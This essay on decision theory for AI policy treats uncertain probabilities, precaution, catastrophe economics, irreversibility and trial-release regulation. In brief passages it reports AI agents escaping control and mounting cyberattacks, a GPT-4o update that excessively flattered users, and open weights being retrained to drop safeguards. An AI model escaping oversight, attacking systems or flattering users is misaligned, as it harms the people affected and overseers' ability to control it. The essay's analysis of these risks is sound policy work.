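Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, look for a better rule. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each, 10 black and 10 white in total, but nobody knows how the colours are divided. A coin toss picks the urn, so the chance of drawing black is exactly one half. A player who learns which urn was picked can no longer put a single number on the chance of black, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1 before she learns this.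 Afterwards its lowest expected value is −1, so she refuses it, and she would pay up to 1 beforehand not to be told which urn was picked.

Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which allows any action unless another has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. They show that this rule sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it. In the first AI table, with the chance of catastrophe between 1 and 20 percent, the rule allows both proceeding and slowing. It excludes halting, because slowing does better throughout the range. This advice is modest, but it doesn't turn a wide range of probabilities into a firm case for either side.

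The objection about information is more serious for AI policy than for a single bet, because people on both sides want governments to learn as they go. A government that followed Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule might decline to commission a test of a new model if it expected the results to widen its range of probabilities. It might also announce that it would act on a certain test result, then not act when that result arrived.

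### Outcomes that nobody can list

All these rules require a complete list of outcomes, which nobody has for AI. Adding a column called "something else", with the same payoff for every policy, would not change how equal weights or minimax regret rank the policies. Maximin's ranking would also stay the same, unless the new payoff was the worst outcome for two or more policies, which would then tie.

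She could make any of the rules pick any policy by changing the policies' payoffs. Some decision theorists drop the columns and compare only the sets of consequences that each action might have. This helps a person who can't say when each consequence would follow, but it still requires her to know what the possible consequences are.

She may still have reasons to think one policy would cope better with surprises. If the surprise is a new kind of accident, slower development gives people more time to notice it and respond. If it is a disease that only a better AI could help cure, faster development has the advantage. Expecting surprises is therefore not a reason to prefer either policy without some idea of which kind to expect.

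## What the possibility of catastrophe adds

The rules for choosing without probabilities treat extinction like any other payoff. Many people think a loss nobody can recover from needs its own rule. The best-known candidate is the precautionary principle, which entered environmental policy in the late twentieth century.

### The precautionary principle

In its weak form, the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a danger does not justify delaying measures against it. The version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration covers threats of serious or irreversible damage and asks only for cost-effective measures. This is hard to object to, but it gives little guidance, since someone who accepts it may still think a particular precaution costs too much. It does count against the Adam Smith Institute's view that others should step in only after someone has proven actual harm.

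Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is a reason to act. If an activity might cause serious harm, people should restrict it until its supporters show that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rules out every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from its side effects, but others may die without it. Similarly, releasing an AI model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, while withholding it might delay a vaccine. Sunstein thought the strong form seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

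He still thought catastrophes deserve special treatment. He proposed that when people can't assign probabilities and some outcomes would be catastrophic, they should try to eliminate the worst of them, while paying attention to what they would give up to do so. This means using maximin in a limited set of cases.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner described those cases more exactly in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He took three conditions from John Rawls's account of when maximin is reasonable, and added the last one below:

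- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option secures.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The threats are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller meets neither of Gardiner's first two conditions, since she can look up the odds of a plane crash and cares a great deal about the job in Chicago. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and instead offers several practices from navigation that nobody can rank from weak to strong. But the conditions are useful even if they describe only one kind of precaution, because they show what people disagree about.

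### Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions

The main premise of the case against planning is that nobody can assign probabilities to the effects of advanced AI. This is also a premise of the case for precaution. Some people reject it because they think the available estimates, such as those from surveys of AI researchers, have some value.

Precaution may be justified even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends "risk-avoidance", the idea that people should give extra weight to worse scenarios. On this view, someone who knew that the chance of extinction was exactly 2 percent could reasonably give it more than 2 percent of the weight in her decision.

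The requirement that threats be realistic is meant to exclude fanciful disasters. Hopster notes that other philosophers have proposed similar tests, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The cyberattacks by OpenAI's escaped agents make loss of control a realistic threat on a small scale. It is much less clear that they make extinction a realistic threat, because a system would have to become far more capable and defeat every attempt to stop it. There is also some tension in the requirement, since calling a threat realistic is already a rough judgement about its probability. Gardiner's argument requires that people can make that judgement even when they cannot give a reliable number. King's remarks on pandemics suggest that they can.

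Few people dispute that extinction is unacceptable, but they disagree about whether caution avoids it. If a country slows down alone and its rivals carry on, its worst possible outcome is still unacceptable.

The promised benefits of AI are the biggest problem for Gardiner's principle. A rich society might care little about becoming richer, but supporters of AI also promise cures for cancer and an end to poverty. Someone dying of cancer has a lot to gain above the minimum. A supporter of caution can reply that a slowdown only postpones the cures. That is true for humanity as a whole, but people who die in the meantime would miss them. So the principle applies most clearly to people who doubt the promises or are already well off.

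### Weitzman's argument from unknown spread

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) reached a similar conclusion using ordinary expected utility, without any special rule for catastrophes. It assumed that people must learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary.

Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An outcome at least 6 units below the average has a chance of about one in a billion if the standard deviation is 1, and about 2.3 percent if it is 3. The overall chance is therefore about 1.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3. More data would help, but disasters are rare, so people get few observations of the part of the distribution that matters most.

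When Weitzman let the standard deviation take any positive value, averaging over those values gave a distribution with a "fat tail". The probability of an extreme outcome still falls as the outcome gets worse, but much more slowly than under a normal distribution.

He combined this with the fact that extra income is worth more to poor people. Let *c* be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose that one more unit is worth *c*^(−γ). With γ = 2, a society left with a tenth of its consumption values an extra unit 100 times as much. If *y* is the logarithm of *c* and *f*(*y*) is its probability density, the expected value of one more unit in the future, before any discount for time, is

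∫ e^(−γ*y*) *f*(*y*) d*y*

With γ = 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows a hundredfold each time consumption falls by a factor of ten. Under a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability density eventually falls faster than that value grows, so the expected value is finite. Under a fat-tailed distribution, the density falls too slowly. For example, if the density is inversely proportional to the tenth power of the distance from the average, it falls by only about 61 percent between the tenth tenfold drop in consumption and the eleventh, while the value of an extra unit grows a hundredfold. The expected value is therefore infinite, and a society would give up almost anything today to have a little more in the worst cases. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

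Weitzman didn't believe that anyone should spend an infinite amount, so he set a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to the value of a "statistical civilization", which is like the figures governments use for the value of a human life. Nobody knows this value. In his example, civilisation is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, γ is 2, and the chance of a catastrophe that ends life is half a percent. People should be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. If the value is 100 times annual consumption, the same formula gives about 33 percent. The floor makes the answer finite, but that answer depends heavily on the level of the floor.

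Weitzman concluded that analysts should not leave out extreme outcomes just because their probabilities are vague. He also admitted he didn't know how much caution his result justified, or whether taking it literally would "freeze all progress". He pointed out that remedies for climate change, such as nuclear power, may have fat tails of their own, which is close to Sunstein's objection.

### Nordhaus's reply

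William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, which do not hold in many uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) develops the criticism. In Weitzman's formula, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that reasoned this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept very small chances of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

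Nordhaus also asked whether economic disasters have tails as fat as the theorem requires. He looked at output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found many severe declines, often because of wars. But very large declines were so rare that he estimated γ would have to be at least 4, higher than economists usually observe, for the expected value to become infinite. This is fair evidence about ordinary disasters, but it is weak evidence about AI because a country that collapses can still trade with its neighbours and get help from them, while a worldwide catastrophe would leave no neighbours able to help.

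His point about policy applies better to AI. The theorem doesn't compare policies. If nobody can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect what people do, however bad they are. The danger of extinction is therefore a reason to slow AI only if slowing it would reduce that danger, which is the same condition as in the argument with Cowen.

Weitzman had answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009). He said his ideas didn't depend on the particular mathematics, and that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so if that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's recommendations are also sensitive to the choice of function. This is a good reply, but it shows only that both men's figures are fragile.

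Nordhaus and Weitzman agreed on more than their dispute suggests. Nordhaus accepted that unlikely disasters can matter a great deal even when the expected loss is finite, and he included "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify careful attention. Weitzman also listed "runaway computer systems", but he ranked climate change as the more serious danger, based on what he called little more than raw intuition. He worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth, and about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless mutations. We have neither kind of evidence about AI systems more capable than people.

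### When there are several catastrophes to prevent

Weitzman counted perhaps half a dozen dangers on the scale of climate change. If each justifies a large sacrifice, a society may not be able to make them all. *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows that preventing every catastrophe may not be worth the cost, even when preventing each one would be if it were the only one, so a government that assesses them one at a time can choose badly.

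In an invented example, a society faces five dangers, and removing each would cost a quarter of its remaining income. After removing four, it has 32 percent of its original income. If γ is 2, giving up a dollar then hurts about ten times as much as it did at the start. The fifth danger may be no less serious than the others, but removing it is much harder to justify.

The problem hardly arises when the costs are small. Testing AI models for their ability to help someone make a pathogen would not leave a country too poor to monitor asteroids. But anybody who claims that the danger from AI justifies giving up most of a society's expected growth could not rely on the size of that danger alone. She would also have to compare that use of resources with work on pandemics and nuclear war.

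### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the danger of AI against its benefits. He treats extinction as the death of everyone alive and gives death a utility of zero, so the loss is finite. He finds that the acceptable risk depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to her welfare. If γ is 2, doubling her consumption from today's level adds as much welfare as then raising it from the doubled level to infinity.

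In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year people use it. He says he made up the risk for illustration. For an American, a year of life is worth about six times annual consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. People should therefore use the AI at first. As they get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

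With γ at 1, people should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk that everyone dies has reached one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead, it is as bad from the start as losing 12 percent of consumption, and they should never begin.

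In his other model, humanity gambles once, and either goes extinct or survives and gets the benefits. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
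| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The acceptable risk is only 7.1 percent, even for infinite wealth, because utility rises much less than consumption. On the scale Jones uses when γ is 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and a year with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Giving up a certain 6 for a chance of 7 makes sense only if the risk is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of this gain without the gamble, which halves the acceptable risk at the rates Jones assumes.

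The prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. This helps to settle when Gardiner's condition about gains holds. Rich people have little to gain above the minimum if AI would mainly make them richer, but a lot to gain if it would double their lifespans. Jones also notes that people in poor countries would accept larger gambles, because extra consumption is worth more to them. An AI policy that suits wealthy Americans may therefore look far too cautious to people in poor countries.

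Some of the results are hard to accept. When Jones gives the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90 percent if AI delivers both infinite consumption and longer lives, because every later generation would live longer too. He acknowledges that his models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and that many people disagree. The models also leave out the option of making AI safer before using it. If people could get the same medicines a little later at a much lower risk, the high figures in the last two columns would not be a reason to hurry.

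### How much to spend on reducing the danger

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

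Not all of this spending would work, so Jones assumes that it can remove at most half the danger, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter. With a 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which would lower the chance of extinction to 0.67 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of output in response to Covid, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

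He then ran 10 million simulations, with an extinction risk from 0 to 2 percent and a wide range for the other assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in 33 percent of them, usually because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it.

The assumption about how well spending works is the weakest part, because nobody knows what a dollar of safety research achieves. If spending were a fifth as effective as in Jones's main case, the right amount to spend would be zero. He has also said that he can't give an exact figure, according to Gilson (2026). But the paper makes a reasonable argument that the right amount could be large. The argument doesn't depend on slowing AI down, so somebody who opposes a slowdown for fear of China could accept it in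 full.

### If people can give only a range

All of Jones's results start from probabilities, and a believer in radical uncertainty would say that he has no basis for them. His simulations face the same objection, because treating every risk between 0 and 2 percent as equally likely is also a choice of probabilities.

His thresholds are still useful to someone who will give only a range for the risk. Suppose γ is 2 and AI would bring 10 percent growth but would not lengthen lives. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9 percent, so someone who puts the risk between 0.1 and 3 percent should accept the gamble, and someone who puts it between 10 and 50 percent should refuse. If a person's range is 1 to 20 percent, the threshold falls inside it and the model doesn't settle the choice. If AI would also lengthen lives, the threshold rises to 29 percent and that person should accept. Whether AI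 will extend life therefore matters more to their decision than a better estimate of the danger.

The advice on spending also holds across a fairly wide range of risk estimates. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend is 8.3 percent of output if the risk is 0.5 percent, and 23.2 percent if the risk is 2 percent. People who place the risk anywhere between 0.5 and 2 percent should therefore agree on spending at least 8.3 percent of output. But if their range extends down to 0.1 percent, or if they doubt that the spending would work, spending nothing could also be right.

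Someone who rejects even a range can't use these models to argue for caution. She can't use them to argue for speed either, because the expected benefits of AI are just as uncertain as the dangers. She is left with Gardiner's questions about which threats are realistic and how much the gains matter, and answering them still takes some knowledge of AI.

### Whether AI would prevent other catastrophes

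The possibility of catastrophe can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Cowen suggests that AI would help with other threats to human survival, and some economic theory supports a related argument. Jones reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell think humanity may be in a "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to be very dangerous but not enough wealth to pay for protection. If so, faster growth might be safer because it would shorten that period.

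Suppose engineered plagues carry a 0.2 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and advanced AI would remove this danger. Getting such AI ten years earlier would avoid a risk of about 2 percent. If the faster pace added 1 percentage point to the danger from AI itself, the overall risk would fall, but if it added 5, the overall risk would rise. These numbers are invented, and anyone who thinks the danger from AI is impossible to estimate has the same problem estimating the benefit of getting AI earlier.

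The argument also works only for dangers that last until people have some protection. If the danger comes from each new invention, reaching the same inventions sooner doesn't avoid it. AI could also make plagues more likely, and one of the two worst cases that Jones described to Gilson is a virus designed with AI's help. A government that took both possibilities seriously could speed up AI for detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines, while being slower to allow general systems that would also help an attacker.

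## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting to learn

Extinction is the most extreme irreversible mistake, but lesser mistakes can also be hard to undo. People who favour adaptation expect to correct mistakes as they go, so they need to know which steps in the AI transition they could reverse. Economists have a theory of irreversible steps, which began with a question about wilderness.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how much wild land people should develop when they don't yet know how much they will value it untouched. Suppose a company wants to dam a canyon. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of the electricity with the expected value of the canyon, and favors the dam if the electricity is worth more. But nobody can restore a flooded canyon, so people can use whatever they learn about its value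 over the next twenty years only if it is still there. A government that ignores the value of keeping that choice open will approve too many dams.

The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect. It applies even to someone who cares only about the average outcome and not about risk. The OECD calls the missing item "quasi-option value", the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. It is a form of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. But if nobody will ever learn more about the canyon, this argument gives no reason to wait.

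### One gamble, different advice

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new AI system. The system yields 10 in each of two periods if the technology is good and −8 in each if it is bad, and the two cases are equally likely. Keeping the system out yields 0.

In the first case, nobody can reverse deployment, and the government learns after the first period whether the technology is good, whether or not it deploys. Deploying now yields 20 or −16, an average of 2. If the government waits, it gets nothing in the first period and then deploys only if the technology is good, which yields 10 or 0, an average of 5. The ordinary calculation favours deploying now because it compares that only with never deploying, which yields 0, and leaves out the
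better option of waiting.

If the government can reverse deployment, it loses 8 from a bad technology once instead of twice. Deploying now then yields either 20 or −8, an average of 6, while waiting is still worth 5. Because deploying now doesn't rule out any later choice, the government only has to consider whether the first period is worthwhile in itself, and that period is worth 1 on average.

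Now suppose that the government can learn the truth only through deployment. If it waits, it will know no more in the second period than in the first, and it will face the same gamble with only one period left, so waiting is worth 1. Irreversible deployment in the first period is still worth 2, so it is now the better choice.

| Can the government undo deployment? | What reveals the truth? | Deploy now | Wait | Deploy now if the chance of good is above |
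|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Time | 2 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Yes | Time | 6 | 5 | 0.44 |
| No | Only use | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Yes | Only use | 6 | 1 | 0.29 |

The government is equally uncertain in every row, so its uncertainty can't be what changes the advice.

The last column no longer assumes even odds. Let *p* be the chance that the technology is good. In the first row, deploying now is worth 20*p* − 16(1 − *p*) and waiting is worth 10*p*, so the two are equal when *p* is 16/26, or about 0.62. In the second row, deploying now is worth 20*p* − 8(1 − *p*) and equals 10*p* when *p* is 8/18, or about 0.44. The threshold is also 0.44 in the third row, where waiting halves the expected value of deploying, so the two are equal only when both are worth nothing. Below that, the government should never deploy. In the fourth row, deploying is worth more than nothing when *p* is above 8/28, or about 0.29.

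In the ordinary expected-value calculation, irreversible deployment becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.44. But if the truth will emerge whether or not the government deploys, it would do better to wait when *p* is between 0.44 and 0.62. A government that knows only that *p* lies between 0.5 and 0.6 should therefore wait in the first row of the table and deploy in the other three. A more precise estimate of *p* would not change its choice, but learning whether it could reverse the deployment might.

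Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. In the first row, learning raises the value of waiting from 1 to 5, so the information is worth 4. A company considering an irreversible investment would instead compare the 5 with the 2 it could earn by going ahead, and value the option to postpone at 3. The two figures differ by 1 because waiting without learning would give up one period of a gamble worth having. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the company's measure of option value well known in the 1990s, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how it relates to his earlier work with Arrow.

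### Gradual adoption when harm may be permanent

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied this reasoning to AI. In its model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which would be a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the disaster does more damage the better the technology has become. As time passes without a disaster, people learn that one is less likely to come.

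If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch once

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ ÷ (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ ÷ (ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by producing *Q*ₙ with the new technology instead of *Q*ₒ with the old. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket adds the old output the sector would permanently lose and the lasting damage it would do, where δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, ρ is the discount rate, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the two growth rates.

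Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50 percent chance that a sector could switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, the last sectors should switch after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, they should wait almost 60 years.

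People should be slower to adopt a better technology because faster growth also makes a permanent disaster worse, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. This holds only for sectors where the damage would exceed the output, and only after some time has passed. By the formula above, the safest sectors should start after about 18 years at the lower growth rate but after 9 at the higher one.

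I would not put much weight on the exact dates. The discount rate is 4 percent, so a permanent loss counts for 500 times its first year's size at 3.8 percent growth, compared with 71 times at 2.6 percent. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so nobody has a reason to adopt it quickly. If it started more than 25 percent better, the safest sectors should adopt it at once. Acemoglu and Lensman advise interpreting the results with caution and say that faster adoption can be right if regulation prevents misuse.

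Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax that differs by sector would fix both problems, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler rule lets the less dangerous sectors choose freely and keeps the technology out of the most dangerous ones until later. A regulator needs only a rough ranking of the sectors by danger to apply this rule, which takes much less knowledge than forecasting the transition.

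### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans changed one of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions and reached very different advice. He pointed out that people in their model learn about the danger even if nobody uses the technology, as if they could study it in a laboratory. In his own two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

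If people can reverse adoption, they should then adopt fully at once whenever the chance of harm is below

(1 + δ)*b* ÷ (*d* + δ*b*)

where *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the damage, and δ is now the weight on the second period. (Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own derivation gives a plus.) In the example above, *b* is 10, *d* is 18 and δ is 1. The threshold is then about 0.71, which is the last row of the table seen from the other side. Even a pessimist may therefore want to start. If she gives the technology only a 35 percent chance of being good, she expects to lose 1.7 in the first period, but she also expects to gain 3.5 in the second, because she will continue only if it is good.

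When people can't reverse adoption, how much they should adopt at first depends on their prior beliefs. Compared with what they would do if they couldn't learn anything, optimists should adopt less, and pessimists may want to adopt a little to learn more.

A partial release can then be better than either a full release or waiting. In the third row of the table, suppose the government releases the system to half its users, which gives it an even chance of discovering any harm. A good technology yields 5 and then 10. A bad one yields −4, followed by another −4 if the government discovers the harm in time to halt the release, or −8 if it doesn't. The average is 2.5, compared with 2 for full release and 1 for waiting. If releasing the system to a tenth of its users were certain to show whether it was harmful, the average would be 4.7, nearly as good as learning for free. The value of a partial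 release therefore depends heavily on how small a trial can be and still teach people something.

The answer depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives Gans's examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use: misinformation, disruption to education, and the replacement of workers. All three depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and physical products, where the test resembles the use. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen also resembles the use, and nobody should want to learn the result from real use. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption therefore suits the gravest dangers better, while Gans's suits the social and economic ones.

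Gans's model favours full adoption when adoption can be reversed, partly because a trial on half the economy is only half as informative. He gives policymakers more cautious advice in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he rejects a pause but recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit them.

### Testing, liability and approval

Companies already run many of these experiments, so a government has to decide whether to intervene. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that a developer can release a system to a limited group, see what happens, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. They also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that a regulator can't observe what developers believe.

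Making developers pay for any damage works perfectly in this model if everyone agrees about the risks, but fails if they don't. Suppose a system would earn its developer $50 million and might do $1 billion of damage. If the developer puts the chance of damage at 1 percent, it expects to pay $10 million and releases the system. If the public puts the chance at 10 percent, it expects a loss of $100 million, which is more than the developer would earn. This problem arises even if the developer can pay in full, so it adds to the earlier objection that a company may be worth less than the damage it does.

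A tax that the regulator sets in advance from its own estimate can stop a bad final release, but it can't make developers choose the right trial size. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so he wants to include too many people. A tax that corrected for this would have to depend on how optimistic he is, and developers would understate their optimism to pay less.

Guerreiro and his co-authors find that the regulator does best by directly controlling the size of a release. It allows full release when the expected harm is small. Otherwise, it limits the first release to a trial, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial, though the company chose it without any such rule.

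The policy is best by the regulator's beliefs, which the model uses to measure welfare. If the developer's optimism is justified, the regulator will hold back good products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability does well when developers know much more than regulators about the risks and disagree little with them. Their treatment of irreversible release is also thin. They represent it by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest. This removes the reason to wait that Arrow and Fisher identified.

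The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) describes a proposal by Claudio Novelli and colleagues to divide a sandbox into phases before, during and after testing, ending with a streamlined compliance check. They want rules that attract innovators as well as ensure compliance. The regulator in the model doesn't have to attract companies, because it can refuse approval to any that skip the trial.

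### A limit for a regulator who knows less than the company

A regulator may not even know what a company could learn from a trial. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a company that learns privately as its research advances, and a regulator who doesn't know what, if anything, the company will learn or how quickly. They assume that nobody can undo the research, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. They use maximin, looking for the rule with the best guaranteed result however the company's learning turns out.

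Under the rule, the company pays a fixed fee to take part and nothing more as its research advances, but it must stop at a hard limit. Below the limit, the company is free to respond to what it finds. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator, who is more cautious, would want it to stop too. The limit is for cases where the company wants to continue and the regulator would want it to stop. Suppose the company will continue if it is at least 60 percent sure that the technology is safe, while the regulator would require 90 percent. After a run of models without an accident, the company may be 75 percent sure and go on. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, such mild optimism can keep growing, and that the regulator's losses then have no bound.

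The limit need not be permanent. If the regulator learns too, it should move the limit as its own beliefs change, but not because the company says it is more confident. This gives governments a reason to employ people who can judge the evidence themselves.

A believer in radical uncertainty could accept the form of this rule more easily than the way its limit is chosen. The regulator doesn't need to predict what anybody will discover. But to choose the limit, it still needs a starting probability that the technology is beneficial and a payoff for each level of research, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the company start with the same probability.

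### Whether delay is irreversible too

Opponents of a slowdown reply that delay does permanent harm as well, since people who die waiting for a cure never get it.

This is true, but the two-period example already includes it. Waiting is worth 5 instead of 10 because half the time it gives up a first-period benefit of 10, and that benefit should include the lives. Anyone who thinks 10 is too low can raise it. In the first row, with the harm still at 8 and even odds, deploying at once becomes the better choice when the benefit per period exceeds 16. Some costs of waiting are permanent, but in Arrow and Fisher's argument waiting is valuable because a government that has waited can still deploy, while one that has deployed irreversibly can't go back.

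Losing a lead to a rival is a stronger objection to waiting, because it could close off the later choice. Suppose that waiting let a rival get permanently ahead and so cut the second-period benefit from 10 to *y*. At even odds, waiting would then be worth *y*/2, and deploying now would be better only if *y* were below 4, meaning that the rival took more than 60 percent of the later benefit.

People disagree about whether the stakes are anything like that. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, deny that the United States and China are in a race, or that a race would be worth running. Babic and Wong (2026) compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag and those who hunt alone get only a rabbit. Each hunter wants to cooperate if he expects the others to, so a joint delay could hold without anyone acting against his own interest. But a hunter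 who doubts that the others will cooperate will hunt the rabbit instead, and China's dismissal of the American companies' call for a slowdown suggests that there is plenty of doubt.

Recent models of competition between companies give reasons both to release early and to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantages of moving first can make companies release systems too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on another model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, of companies racing towards general AI. Where rivals do learn from each other, coming second has a benefit that arguments about losing a lead leave out.

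Rules can also do damage that outlasts them. Gans cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Researchers who leave a field may not return when the law changes. But American officials relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, and the field flourished. Whether a government can end a delay depends on how the rule imposing it is written and who gains from keeping it.

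### Which AI steps people can undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Tests before release had not led the company to hold the update back, but users noticed the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This is close to the last row of the table, where use reveals the harm and someone can stop it. Withdrawing GPT-4o itself was harder. When OpenAI replaced it that August, so many users objected that the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

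Even a successful withdrawal prevents only future use. Someone who has already learned from the model how to make a pathogen will still know how after the server is switched off. The company can also lose the ability to withdraw a hosted model if thieves copy its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it.

Publishing a model's weights is almost impossible to reverse. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, somebody posted the weights online within weeks, and nobody could recall the copies. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to drop its safeguards. Publishing has real benefits, since outsiders can study the model and businesses that rely on it can't lose access. But a developer can host a model for a year before deciding whether to publish it, and publishing right away removes that option. The irreversibility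 effect therefore applies directly, provided that the developer uses the year to look for dangers.

Changes to schools and workplaces are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools have built their teaching around language models, the models may be impossible to remove even if pupils learn less. A company that replaces its translators can hire translators again, but if no one has hired beginners for ten years, few experienced ones will be left. Displaced workers' earnings may not recover either. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms were in trouble were still earning about 25 percent less five years later.

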